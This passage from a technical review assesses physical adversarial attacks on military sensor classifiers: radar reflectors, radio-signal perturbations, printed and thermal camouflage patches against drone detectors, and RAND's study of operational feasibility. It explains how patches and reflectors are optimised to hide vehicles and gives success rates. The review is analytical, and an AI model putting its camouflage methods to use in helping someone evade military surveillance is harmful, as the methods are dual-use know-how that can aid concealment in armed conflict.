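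Some of these scatterers were still impossible because the program could put them in the radar shadow, where there is no pulse to reflect. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) avoids this by allowing scatterers only on the vehicle. The restriction seems to weaken the attack only a little. Brignac, Tian and colleagues ran both attacks on 500 MSTAR images in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026). With three scatterers, each attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 90 percent to about 30 percent.

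Lemeire and colleagues found that their attack worked less often when the attacker didn't know the viewing angle. When the attacker knew the angle, a single well-placed corner reflector fooled the model up to 99.2 percent of the time. For an unknown angle, they simulated four reflectors with 30-centimetre sides, each facing a different quarter of the compass, and the rate fell to 69.1 percent. It was 40.7 percent with three reflectors and 82.2 percent with eight.

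Four reflectors placed at random positions, with the same all-round coverage, fooled the model only 7.4 percent of the time. That comparison is strong evidence that the attack exploits the model and doesn't just add bright clutter.

Lemeire and colleagues had to assume in their simulation how bright a reflector would look beside a tank, because MSTAR's images have no absolute brightness scale. They did not model pulses that bounce between reflector and hull, or cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. A crew would also have to realign the reflectors after moving. According to Lemeire and colleagues' review, nobody has physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a SAR system, although RAND has examined radar reflectors in its feasibility study.

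Newer attacks are not always closer to practical use in the field. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) warp the image slightly, allowing the background to shift further than the vehicle. This fooled eight networks 78.6 percent of the time on average. They concede that the distortion is still difficult to produce physically, but suggest that a jammer sending false echoes might one day do it.

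The more useful finding may be that the attack works because the networks rely heavily on the background. In MSTAR, all the images of one vehicle type show the same physical scene from different angles, so a network can learn to recognize the field along with the tank.

### Radio signals and the path between antennas

Radio classifiers have a different weakness for attackers to exploit, and a different obstacle. A common task is to identify a signal's modulation, the way a transmitter varies a wave to carry data. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, attacked a network that tells eleven modulation types apart, using a public set of 220,000 samples. They describe what the receiver picks up as

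r = H₁x + H₂δ + n

where x is the genuine signal, δ the attacker's addition and n the noise. H₁ and H₂ stand for what happens to each on its way through the air. Earlier experiments had in effect left H₂ out, as if the attacker could write directly into the receiver's memory.

The radio path weakens the perturbation δ and shifts its phase. In Kim's simulated urban channel, distance alone reduces each value to about one five-hundredth at ten times the reference distance, before random fading. The phase shift can matter even more. If the path shifts the phase of one value of δ by an angle θ, that value's remaining push towards a classification error is proportional to cos θ. A shift of 60 degrees halves the effect, 90 degrees cancels it, and a larger shift helps the defender.

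At low power, attacks that ignored the path from attacker to receiver (H₂) did little better than no attack. An attacker who knows H₂ can rotate each value in advance to cancel the path's rotation, and put more power where the path carries it best. Kim and colleagues found that this lowered the classifier's accuracy considerably, but the same transmission failed against a second receiver elsewhere, whose path was different. Learning H₂ would be hard in practice, since an enemy receiver that only listens sends no signal for the attacker to measure. Kim's group therefore also designed attacks that use only the typical statistics of the path. They computed the best perturbation for each of many simulated paths and took the direction these perturbations have in common.

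Kim and colleagues assume that the perturbation arrives exactly in step with the signal. An attacker cannot compute a perturbation fitted to 128 particular samples until the signal is known, and if the perturbation arrives even slightly late, it will line up with the wrong samples. A universal perturbation, a single pattern designed to work on any signal, removes the need to know the signal in advance, but it still loses power along the way.

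Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, tested adversarial perturbations against networks that recognise individual transmitters by tiny flaws in their hardware. They recorded ten commercial devices that use LoRa, a low-power radio technology. With full knowledge of the system, a perturbation tailored to each packet fooled one network 96.2 percent of the time. A universal perturbation, built with almost no prior knowledge, succeeded 81.7 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that an attack can work with little knowledge of the system, but weak evidence that it could be delivered by radio, because Ma and colleagues added the perturbation to the processed recordings just before the classifier, which they describe as the worst case.

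Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) list further obstacles for radio attackers in their review *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*. An attacker normally cannot query the classifier, and any signals the attacker collects to train a surrogate have travelled a different path from those the target receives. An attack designed for a model that takes waveforms as input may not work on one that takes frequency data. However, an attacker can strengthen the perturbation by using several antennas.

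Spectrum sensing, in which a radio listens for a free channel before it transmits, can be attacked by cruder methods. Kim and colleagues describe earlier work in which an attacker transmits during the listening period to falsify what the radio senses. In another attack, the attacker uses a neural network to learn the pattern of a radio's transmissions and jams only those that would have got through. Neither attack needs a finely shaped waveform, so distortion along the signal's path weakens them less. The first is also close to ordinary jamming, and would probably deceive a simple energy detector as well as a neural network.

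A perturbation is easiest to deliver when the sender adds it to its own signal. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) studies a transmitter that does this to keep an eavesdropper's classifier from identifying the modulation. The signal and perturbation leave the same antenna together, so they stay synchronized and follow the same path. However, the intended receiver must still be able to decode the message.

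### Relaxing the assumptions

Nearly all the highest success rates above come from white-box tests. When Peng and colleagues designed three scatterers using one network and tried them on another, the average success rate dropped from 87.2 to 25.7 percent. The pixel attack that made the smallest changes succeeded almost every time on the network it was designed for, but only 0.7 percent of the time when transferred. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) tests an even harder case, in which the attacker has only computer-generated radar images but the target models were trained on real ones. Attacks with three scatterers succeeded 26 percent of the time on average, and 35 percent with a technique that improves transfer.

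Attacks can therefore work without inside knowledge of the target model, but they succeed in only a quarter to a third of attempts. That would poorly protect a launcher under repeated surveillance. The success rate can be much higher for particular pairs of models. Lemeire's reflectors, designed on one network, fooled another 76.9 percent of the time. But an attacker without access to the target would not know whether an attack designed on its own model would transfer that well.

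Retraining a network on attack images can protect it, but the defender has to guess the right kind of attack. Peng and colleagues retrained a network on images with added scatterers, which raised its accuracy against three scatterers from 8.1 to 46.3 percent and lowered its accuracy on clean images by less than one point. But its accuracy against a standard pixel attack fell from 41.9 to 13.4 percent. Training against that pixel attack instead left accuracy against three scatterers at only 10.9 percent. The warping attack of Zhang, Qin and colleagues still succeeded 63 percent of the time against a network trained to resist pixel changes.

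Brignac and colleagues avoid that guess by using a generative model to redraw the vehicle from ten other angles, then taking a vote among the classifier's predictions for those images. With three scatterers on the vehicle, this brought accuracy back to about 86 percent. But they did not test an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Attack studies in this field likewise tend to assume that the defender does not adapt.

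The reliance on a few datasets is harder to relax, because so many researchers share them. A dozen MSTAR papers may agree partly because they all use images of the same vehicles taken by the same radar. Zhang, Qin and colleagues also split the images at random, so many test images probably have close matches in the training set, taken from almost the same angle. Radio researchers also reuse shared data. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) still uses a public dataset from 2018, and only the part recorded at one signal-to-noise ratio.

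Cropping may exaggerate the attacks' effectiveness the most. An MSTAR classifier receives an image with a vehicle already in the center and must choose among ten types. In use, software first has to find the vehicle in a wide scene, and bright reflectors might make that easier. The scoring is also lenient because any wrong label counts as a success. An attack succeeds, for example, if it makes the classifier mistake a T-62 tank for a T-72 or the reverse, though a reviewer would still know from either label that the vehicle is a tank.

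## Physical trials of printed patches and painted camouflage

A pattern computed for one fixed image usually stops working when printed, because the camera records it smaller, tilted, slightly blurred and in different colours. Researchers who attack real cameras mostly deal with this by simulating many such changes while they compute the pattern.

### Optimising for the average view

Engineers call the method expectation over transformation. The computer starts with a random patch p. In each round it draws an image x from a training set X and a transformation t from a set T of likely changes, such as shrinking, turning or brightening the patch, and pastes the changed patch into the image. The detector f, whose weights θ stay fixed, processes the result. The loss L measures how far the output is from the answer y′ that the attacker wants, and the computer adjusts the patch to reduce it. Braunegg,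 Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, state the goal as

p̂ = arg min over p of E[ L(f_θ(t(x, p)), y′) ], with x drawn from X and t from T

where E is the average over all images and transformations, and p̂ is the patch with the lowest average loss. Such a patch is seldom the best one for any single view. It works tolerably across the views in T, and the attacker has no assurance about the rest.

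A patch also has to survive the printer. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, who wanted to hide cars, used the loss

L = max(S) + 0.01 × NPS + 2.5 × TV

S is the set of objectness scores, each the detector's confidence from 0 to 1 that a box contains any object. NPS, the non-printability score, grows as the patch's colours move away from those a printer can produce. TV, or total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimising it favours smooth areas over fine speckle.

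In Wise and Plested's on-screen tests, a patch computed without simulated changes in rotation, brightness or cropping cut the detector's mAP to 43.5 percent, and one computed with them cut it to 12.8 percent.

### Angle and size

*Patch Attack Invariance* (Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina, 2021), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), measured how quickly a patch stops working as the camera moves. The researchers simulated the patches instead of printing them. They calculated how a flat patch would look from each position, pasted the result into photographs and ran an image classifier whose weights they had. Each patch was meant to make the classifier output one of 15 chosen classes, and they tested every position on 320 images.

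Success dropped steeply once the patch was turned about 60 degrees sideways (yaw), and at 70 degrees it was almost always zero. Training on views of up to 60 degrees widened the range of angles at which a patch worked well but did not remove the cutoff. A flat patch looks half as wide at 60 degrees as it does head-on, and about a third as wide at 70 degrees, so little of the pattern reaches the model.

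Most patches trained only in the upright position succeeded almost every time when upright but failed as soon as they were rotated within the picture, as happens when a drone circles above a vehicle. Patches trained on all rotations worked at every angle but less reliably, with success rates of 40 to 80 percent for the middle third of the target classes. Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, call this a "jack-of-all-trades, master of none" problem. They also identify the patch's size in the image as the main factor in its success. Because people notice bigger patches more easily, the team designed semi-transparent ones and measured how much the transparency reduced their effectiveness.

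Only a drone directly overhead sees a patch on a flat roof head-on. A drone flying at an altitude of 100 metres sees the roof at more than 60 degrees from the vertical until it is within about 170 metres horizontally. If it can detect vehicles from farther away, it first sees the roof at an angle where the patch probably fails.

Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, studied how patch size matters when hiding aircraft seen from above. Wise and Plested found these patches too conspicuous. Most of the team worked at the Dutch research institute TNO, and two worked at the Dutch defence ministry. They had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv2, and pasted patches onto aircraft in 850 test images cut from satellite and aerial pictures. For comparison, they also tested patches of random noise of the same size.

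A patch with a computed pattern, one fifth as wide and high as the box around the aircraft, cut average precision (the single-class version of mAP) to 5.6 percent, while a noise patch of the same size cut it to 52.3 percent. With patches half as wide as these, average precision was 37.8 percent for the computed pattern and 94.0 percent for noise. The larger computed patch would hide more aircraft, but the smaller one is better evidence that the pattern itself matters, because noise had much less effect at that size.

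Changes that would make the patch more practical also weakened it. Average precision was 83.3 percent with the patch beside the aircraft instead of on top, and a less colourful version lost much of its effect. The large patch, shrunk to the small size, lowered average precision by 23.6 points compared with noise, while the patch trained at the small size lowered it by 56. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to perform about as well as the digital one, but they had not put one on an aircraft.

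### Twenty photographers and sixty patches

Braunegg's team at MITRE printed patches meant to make a detector report an object that was not there, such as a person, a suitcase or a cat. The team computed one round and one square patch for each combination of ten object classes and three detectors, 60 in all, and printed them about 25 centimetres wide. In the summer of 2019, 20 volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the patches with their phones, indoors and outdoors, from whatever distances and angles they liked.

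Patches made with full knowledge of the detector produced the intended class on screen 50, 23 and 39 percent of the time for the three detectors. In the photographs, the rates were 17, 6 and 3 percent. Patches made for one detector and tested on another had rates of 0 to 14 percent in the photographs.

For the intended class, most of the drop was associated with the patches' smaller size in the image, and printing and lighting were probably not the main reason for it. The patches filled 5 to 25 percent of the image in the on-screen test, but typically about 2 percent in the photographs. For patches that filled less than a tenth of the image, the on-screen rates were already down to 7, 3 and 5 percent, and the photographed rates were 15, 1 and 1 percent.

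If any false object counts as a success, the photographed patches' success rates rise to 43, 20 and 29 percent, but these figures are harder to interpret. The detectors often labelled round patches as umbrellas or frisbees and square ones as televisions or books, and Braunegg and colleagues suspect that the bright colours caused the many reports of kites. The volunteers did not photograph ordinary colourful cards for comparison, so some of these errors may be unrelated to the computed pattern.

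### Cars filmed from a balcony and a drone

Du and colleagues, from two universities in South Australia, were among the first to film printed patches from above. They retrained the detector YOLOv3 on overhead pictures of cars and attacked it with full knowledge of the model. One design was a sheet of coated paper, 1.19 by 0.84 metres, on the car's roof. The other surrounded the car with three strips on the ground, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, so a driver could park inside the pattern. They filmed a side street from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

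On screen, the roof patch lowered the objectness score by an average of 71 percent in the street and 88 percent in the car park. Outdoors, the street results were similar, with reductions of 66 to 80 percent, but the car park results ranged from 79 percent for a blue car in the shade to 25 percent for a white one in the sun. The ground strips lowered the score more than the roof patch on screen, by 81 percent in the street, but outdoors they lowered it by only 57 percent for a grey car and 25 percent for a white one.

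A patch makes a detector miss a car only if it lowers the car's score below the detection threshold. Suppose a car scores 0.9 without a patch and the threshold is 0.5. A reduction of 80 percent leaves 0.18, and the detector draws no box. A reduction of 25 percent leaves 0.675, so the detector still draws a box.

The outdoor trial also lacked a random-pattern control, since Du and colleagues compared patched cars only with bare ones. On screen, a random roof patch had lowered the score by 29 percent in the street and 51 percent in the car park. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) repeated the on-screen street test and also measured mAP, which fell from 56 percent to 20 percent with a random roof patch and to 6 percent with a computed one. By that measure, nearly three quarters of the computed patch's effect came from covering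 the roof with any loud pattern. Their outdoor figures match those of the 2021 trial, so they are not a second outdoor test.

Both teams tried adding simulated rain, fog and snow while computing the patch, and both concluded that this did not help. Their objectness scores support that conclusion, but Woo and Lee's mAP figures are slightly at odds with it. The roof patch trained with simulated weather cut mAP to 4.1 percent, compared with 6.0 percent for the one trained without it.

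Attacks have worked less well in trials under harder conditions. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) covered a wider range of vehicle sizes, camera angles and lighting, and it calls such patches "rather brittle" because they were so hard to transfer from the screen to a physical setting.

### Painting a whole vehicle in a renderer

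A roof patch is of little use against a drone that approaches from the side, so other researchers compute a pattern for the entire vehicle. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts with a 3D mesh of the vehicle and a flat image, called a UV texture map, that wraps around the mesh. A rendering program draws the painted vehicle as a camera would see it from a given position, and the detector processes the drawing. If the renderer is differentiable, the computer can calculate how each pixel in the drawing depends on each point of the texture, and from that how the detector's loss depends on the texture. It then adjusts the texture and repeats the process from another position. This is expectation over transformation, applied to camera positions around a solid object instead of rotations of a flat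 patch. According to *R-PGA* (2026), some early studies treated the renderer as a black box and searched for patterns with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best of many candidates.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites earlier research in which the renderer's quality largely limited how well an attack could perform. Simulators also offer only a few vehicle models and scenes, as *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* notes, and a pattern learned in simulation may not work on a real vehicle.

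*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) is a good example of how researchers test adversarial camouflage for cars. In the driving simulator CARLA, the camera viewed the car from eight elevations between 0 and 60 degrees and circled it in two-degree steps. This gave 1,440 viewing directions, more than an outdoor trial could cover. For the physical test, the researchers printed the pattern on 1:24 scale model cars. A model photographed from 2.5 metres looks as large as a real car at 60 metres. The test therefore included real ink and a real lens, but not 60 metres of air or the dirt and dents of a full-size vehicle.

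*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* shows its physical results in pictures of typical cases, taken from many directions and distances. These selected pictures show that the paint can work, but calculating a success rate would require counting the failures too. *VFACamou* (2026) applies rendering to clothing meant to hide people from drones, which is harder because bodies change pose. It also matches the pattern's colours to the surroundings.

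### Patterns for heat cameras

*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out that printed colours do not transfer directly to a thermal camera, which records the heat radiation that objects emit. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists several ways to create a heat pattern, including a board of small light bulbs, clothing with areas of thermal insulation, and boards made of materials with different emissivity. Emissivity is the heat radiation a surface emits as a fraction of what an ideal emitter would emit at the same temperature.

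Many drones carry both kinds of camera, and recent work tries to mislead both with one pattern. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, let the sun do the heating. They model the temperature of a coloured surface as

T_surface = (αG / εσ + T_air⁴)^¼

where α is the share of sunlight the colour absorbs, G the strength of the sunlight, ε the emissivity, σ a physical constant and T_air the air temperature. Black absorbs about 90 percent of sunlight and white about 20 percent, so a printed pattern also becomes a pattern of warm and cool areas. The team photographed coloured foam boards with both types of camera and trained a small network to predict each colour's brightness in infrared. The computer could then optimise one set of colours for both images. Without that network, the success rate in infrared against one detector fell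 from 73.8 to 20.7 percent.

In on-screen tests, the patch hid 58 to 70 percent of the vehicles in a public set of drone images when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and 45 to 57 percent against detectors it was not designed for. For the outdoor test, Long and colleagues put a board 1.2 metres square on a car roof and filmed it with two commercial drones. They describe this evaluation as qualitative, show examples in which the detector misses the car, and give a working range of roughly 10 to 100 metres. They also compare the patch with single-colour boards. The patch hid 71.5 percent of vehicles in visible light and 75.6 percent in infrared, while the single-colour boards hid at most 5.5 and 10.9 percent. They label this comparison as real-world, but the 71.5 percent figure is identical to one of their on-screen results, so the comparison is doubtful evidence of outdoor success.

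The equation also implies that the heat pattern fades after dark, when G is zero and every colour settles at air temperature. This is a weakness because a drone depends most on its thermal camera at night.

*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) combines materials with different emissivities so that the patch does not rely on the sun. A surface emits heat radiation in proportion to εT⁴, where ε is its emissivity and T its absolute temperature, so the brightness ratio between two materials at the same temperature stays the same however warm or cold they are. Polished aluminium has an emissivity of about 0.15 and industrial ceramic about 0.90, so the ceramic emits about six times as much. A coating can give the aluminium a dark visible colour. The method divides the patch into dartboard-like segments and uses a genetic algorithm to choose a material for each from about 20 options.

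This design had the highest success rates in digital tests of the dual-camera patches. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors, it fooled five of them 64 to 82 percent of the time on the same drone images that Long's team used. In simulated snow, desert and city scenes, it succeeded 54 to 59 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for random patches. The test images were all computer-made composites, and the physics is simplified. Huang and colleagues assume the vehicle is warmer than its surroundings, so that its own emission outweighs the heat radiation that the shiny metal reflects from them. If a parked vehicle cools to the temperature of whatever it reflects, the contrast between the two materials largely disappears.

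A defender can respond by adding sensors. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) argues that camouflage cannot remove a vehicle's reflectance, heat and polarisation (the direction in which its reflected light vibrates) all at once. This requires a more complex sensor, whose images have different resolutions and need aligning before the software can combine them.

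### Between the screen and the field

The following table lists the studies that reported success rates or working limits. The on-screen figures are for attackers with full knowledge of the model.

| Study | Sensor | Distance | Pattern size | Attacker's knowledge | Success on screen | Success outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lennon and colleagues | None; patches pasted into photographs | Simulated | Varied with simulated distance | White-box | Near 100% head-on for most classes; zero by 70° | Not tested |
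| Adhikari and colleagues | Satellite and aerial images | Not stated | 10 or 20% of the width and height of the aircraft's box | White-box | Average precision cut to 38 or 6% | Not tested |
| Braunegg and colleagues | Phone cameras | Varied, not measured | 25 cm; about 2% of the photograph, with no real object to cover | White-box; black-box between detectors | Intended class in 23–50% | 3–17% white-box, 0–14% black-box, indoors and outdoors together |
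| Du and colleagues, roof patch | Ordinary cameras on a balcony and a drone | 40 and 60 m | 1 m², much of the roof | White-box | Score cut by 71–88% | Score cut by 25–80% |
| Long and colleagues | Visible and infrared cameras on drones | 10–100 m | 1.2 m square, under a third of the car's surface | White-box on screen; black-box outdoors | 58–70% | Selected examples, no clear rate |
| Huang and colleagues | Visible and infrared images, partly simulated | Simulated | Up to 30% of the vehicle's box | White-box | 64–82%; 54–59% in simulated terrain | Not tested |

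Only Du's team measured a clear effect outdoors on full-size vehicles, and it worked under favourable conditions. It had the detector's weights and computed each patch from at least 500 photographs of the street or car park where it later tested the patch. A launcher crew that does not know where it will halt next week could not prepare a patch this way.

The evidence on viewing angle is more consistent. In outdoor tests by Long and colleagues, the board worked up to about 50 or 60 degrees, close to the cutoff in APL's simulations. *AdvDyn* (2026) also cites severe angles as a reason flat patches fail. The limit probably comes from the geometry of a flat pattern, because it appeared across very different models and methods, so a better algorithm is unlikely to remove it.

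Woo and Lee think the roof patch beat the ground strips outdoors because it stays visible more consistently. The strips' width may also matter. A strip 20 centimetres wide covers few pixels from 40 metres up, so blur that hardly affects a roof patch could wipe out most of the strip's pattern.

Finally, these studies scored each image or frame separately. Du's cameras recorded 25 frames a second, so a patch that hid a car in 80 percent of them would still leave about five detections every second. One detection might be enough for a drone that keeps searching, like the one at Karlskoga.

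## RAND's study of whether attacks would work in an operation

A commander who hides a vehicle under a printed pattern cares more about whether the enemy finds the vehicle than about the detector's score. Zhang and colleagues at RAND studied that question for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. They started from a military task and asked which published attacks would help an army carry it out, the comparison that Gilmer's group had found missing in 2018. They finished the research in August 2021 and published it in December 2022.

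In RAND's scenario, "Blue" (the US military) is looking for a valuable object that belongs to "Red". Blue has cameras, synthetic aperture radar and signals intelligence, in this case intercepted speech. People can look at only a small part of this material, so models search all of it. A fusion system combines the models' detections, and analysts check what the system reports.

Red can hide the object or flood Blue with decoys, but the study covers only hiding. It also assumes that Red has to change the physical scene or the transmitted signal, because if Red had broken into Blue's network, it could do something more damaging there than edit pixels.

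### What secrecy is worth

Zhang and colleagues first measured how much Red gains from knowing Blue's model. They used CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as cars, dogs and ships. Their small network labelled 73 percent of the pictures correctly. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which alters every pixel, as in the earlier toy example. When Red lacked Blue's weights, it used a surrogate model.

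| What Red knows | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Weights, design and training data | 8% |
| Design and training data | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing among ten equally common classes would be right 10 percent of the time, so even the least informed attacker left Blue with a nearly useless classifier. The team suspects that Red's surrogate closely resembled Blue's model because CIFAR-10 is so uniform. Blurring Red's training pictures to imitate a different camera raised Blue's accuracy only from 18 to 20 percent. If an army had its own photographs of enemy launchers, the gap between the two sides' pictures would probably be larger than the one blurring created.

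The report advises Blue to protect its weights and training data first. Complete secrecy gained Blue ten percentage points in this experiment, and the team acknowledges in an endnote that Blue should weigh the drawbacks of secrecy against such small gains.

Two other defences had drawbacks. Blue could split its data, train several models and keep the spares in case Red stole the one in use. But three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored 10 to 12 percent under the black-box attack, worse than the 18 percent for a single model trained on all of it. Shuffling the pixels in a secret order made Red's attacks much less effective, but it lowered Blue's accuracy by 20 percent.

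### A Jeep in the desert

For the outdoor trial, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the Mojave Desert while a hired photographer followed it with a drone. US aviation rules kept the drone below 400 feet (about 120 metres). In the report's example of a real mission, the aircraft flies at 25,000 feet, as far as 250 kilometres from the target. The team put patches on the Jeep and on the ground along its route, the largest of them 4 feet (1.2 metres) square. It attacked three versions of the detector Faster R-CNN, retrained on satellite images, aerial pictures of cars, and drone pictures of a Humvee. The team had the weights of all three.

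Zhang and colleagues report that on-screen patches cut detection to nearly zero, as measured by mAP. The team's technical paper on the same trial, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, reports that the larger of two patches cut the Humvee model's mAP from 71 to 2 percent, while a random patch of that size had no effect. But recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, fell only from 77 to 73 percent. The model still found nearly as many Humvees as before, and its mAP fell because it also drew false boxes. In the car model, the patch did hide vehicles, cutting recall from 62 to 1 percent, although a random patch also cut recall to 38 percent.

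The two publications give different accounts of what happened outdoors. According to the RAND report, the patches interfered with the models until the drone climbed above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team wrote in the technical paper, published six months earlier, that it could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. Part of the difference may come from what counts as working. The report's pictures from 100 feet show the models detecting the Jeep as two objects, which would do little to protect it.

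Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches still produced false detections, so printing had not ruined them. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. The team mainly suspects a problem of scale. The patch for the satellite model was 160 pixels wide, and each pixel in the images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so the digital version represented a square 48 metres across. The paper version was forty times smaller. In one on-screen example, shrinking the patch to 89.5 percent of its size cancelled the attack.

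Zhang and colleagues infer that Red would plausibly need patches at least the size of football fields, usable only for targets that hardly move, but this does not follow for patches in general. The team applied expectation over transformation to only one patch, and varied only its size, so most patches lacked the usual preparation for a moving camera. The roof patch that Du and colleagues filmed was about as large as theirs, yet it had some effect from well above 100 feet. The 100-foot limit also depends on the lens, because a longer lens would resolve the pattern from higher up.

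The detectors were also weak. Before any attack, the satellite model scored an mAP of 5 percent, compared with 22 percent for the baseline in the competition that supplied its images, and it often misclassified the Jeep as a building. The team defends using such detectors by arguing that many real users will also adapt a public model with limited resources and then use it in unfamiliar terrain. That is reasonable, but the trial cannot show how a well-trained military detector would respond. Neither publication gives a success rate for the outdoor frames.

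### One detection every 3.3 seconds

The report also estimates how long a moving vehicle could stay hidden if a patch worked far better than these did. Suppose it fools the detector in 99 percent of frames, and the camera records 30 frames a second. The detector then finds the vehicle in 1 percent of 30 frames, or 0.3 times a second, and the average gap between detections is

1 / (30 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3 seconds

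Zhang and colleagues consider this enough for good software to track the vehicle accurately. At 50 kilometres an hour, the vehicle would travel about 46 metres between detections.

The 99 percent figure is an assumption that favours Red, since results in the outdoor trials by Braunegg, Du and Long were far below it. The study also assumes, in an endnote, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. This favours Blue, because consecutive frames look almost the same and a pattern that works in one will usually work in the next.

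Suppose instead that the video divides into blocks of k frames, and the patch fails throughout one block in a hundred and works throughout the rest. The average wait for a detection is then about 3.3 × k seconds, which is 100 seconds for one-second blocks (k = 30) and nearly 17 minutes for ten-second blocks. Over a long flight the detector still finds the vehicle in 1 percent of frames, but the detections come in bursts. A drone that looks for only ten seconds has a 95 percent chance of at least one detection if the errors are independent, but a 1 percent chance if all ten seconds fall within one block.

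Bursts of detections have some advantages for Blue. A tracker can make better use of 300 consecutive detections than of isolated ones, which it may discard as outliers. Blue can also end a long run of misses by flying to a different angle. Even so, 3.3 seconds is too optimistic for Blue, the side doing the searching.

### Reflectors on radar

For radar, Zhang and colleagues used a version of the MSTAR data with the vehicles pasted into larger scenes, so the model had to find each vehicle as well as classify it. They simulated corner reflectors a foot wide. A reflector at the centre of each vehicle cut mAP from 57 to 32 percent, while reflectors scattered randomly around the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the model on images with the centred reflectors, mAP recovered to 56 percent.

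RAND concludes that reflectors are a poor tactic. Blue can retrain its model, and bright spots may prompt it to send a camera for a closer look. Reflectors large enough to cover an object completely would be hard to move. A transmitter that records the radar's pulses and sends back altered copies would be more capable, but Red would have to track the radar accurately. Because such a transmitter could also deceive human analysts, Red would have no reason to use a signal that fools only the model.

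The reflector test is weak evidence about adversarial attacks because the team did not use the model to choose the central position. The team did try every location for three reflectors on a few images, and found that they worked best bunched around one vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues have since shown in simulation that careful placement around a tank matters a great deal. The retraining result is also limited because the team did not test whether Red could defeat the new model by moving the reflectors. An mAP of 32 percent does not show how many vehicles the model missed and how many it only misclassified.

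### Disguising a voice

In signals intelligence, the team directly compared a sophisticated attack with crude ones against a model that identifies a speaker from a list of known voices. The model correctly identified the speaker 82 percent of the time on average on Mandarin recordings of 100 people.

The sophisticated attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2018, adds faint noise to a recording so that speech-to-text software transcribes a phrase the attacker chose. The RAND team used it to turn "we plan on retreating" into "continue forward" without an audible difference. It lowered the speaker model's accuracy to 70 percent. Making the recording quieter lowered accuracy to 75 percent, adding static lowered it to 56 percent, and reducing the sampling rate (the number of sound measurements per second) lowered it to 32 percent. Cutting the sampling rate by a tenth was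 enough to harm accuracy, and listeners did not notice the change.

This comparison favors the crude methods, because Carlini and Wagner designed their attack for transcription and its effect on speaker identification is incidental. Against the transcription software, the attack succeeded every time in the team's tests and took about a minute of computing per second of speech. But playing the clip into a microphone and sending it by radio ruined the effect.

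Zhang and colleagues also cite FAKEBOB, a 2021 attack that needs only queries to the model. It succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time over the air, though such tests usually take place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. They concede that audio attacks may be approaching operational relevance, a more cautious verdict than they give on cameras and radar.

Blue could counter the crude attacks by training on many sampling rates or by reducing every recording to the lowest one. The result is still bad for the model's owner, because a change that people cannot hear can defeat the model, and it makes little difference that Red needed no knowledge of machine learning.

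### Three sensors and the Uber crash

Zhang and colleagues expected fusion to stop most attacks, since a printed patch does not affect a radar or a radio intercept, but they did not test this experimentally. To examine how fusion can fail, they used a crash that involved no attacker, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

The car carried a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The woman was walking a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the software changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the collision. Each change erased the record of her earlier movement. The software also assumed that anything it classed as "other" was standing still. When it finally identified her, it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's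 path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and the investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

The RAND team concludes that a majority vote among sensors is unsafe, because two of the three had simultaneously failed to identify the woman correctly. It recommends that Blue's software keep a continuous record of each object and match new detections to that record, regardless of their label.

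The voting rule also affects how easily Red can hide. Suppose Red's measures independently defeat the camera 70 percent of the time, the radar 50 percent and the intercepts 30 percent. Against a majority vote, Red must defeat at least two sensors and succeeds half the time. If Blue follows up a detection by any single sensor, Red must defeat all three and succeeds about one time in ten, but Blue's analysts must also check every sensor's false alarms.

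The report's statement that attacks are limited to one kind of sensor is out of date, because Long and colleagues and Huang and colleagues have each designed a pattern to deceive both visible and infrared cameras. Neither team designed its pattern to deceive radar, so the scenario's combination of sensors would still be harder to deceive.

### How far the conclusion reaches

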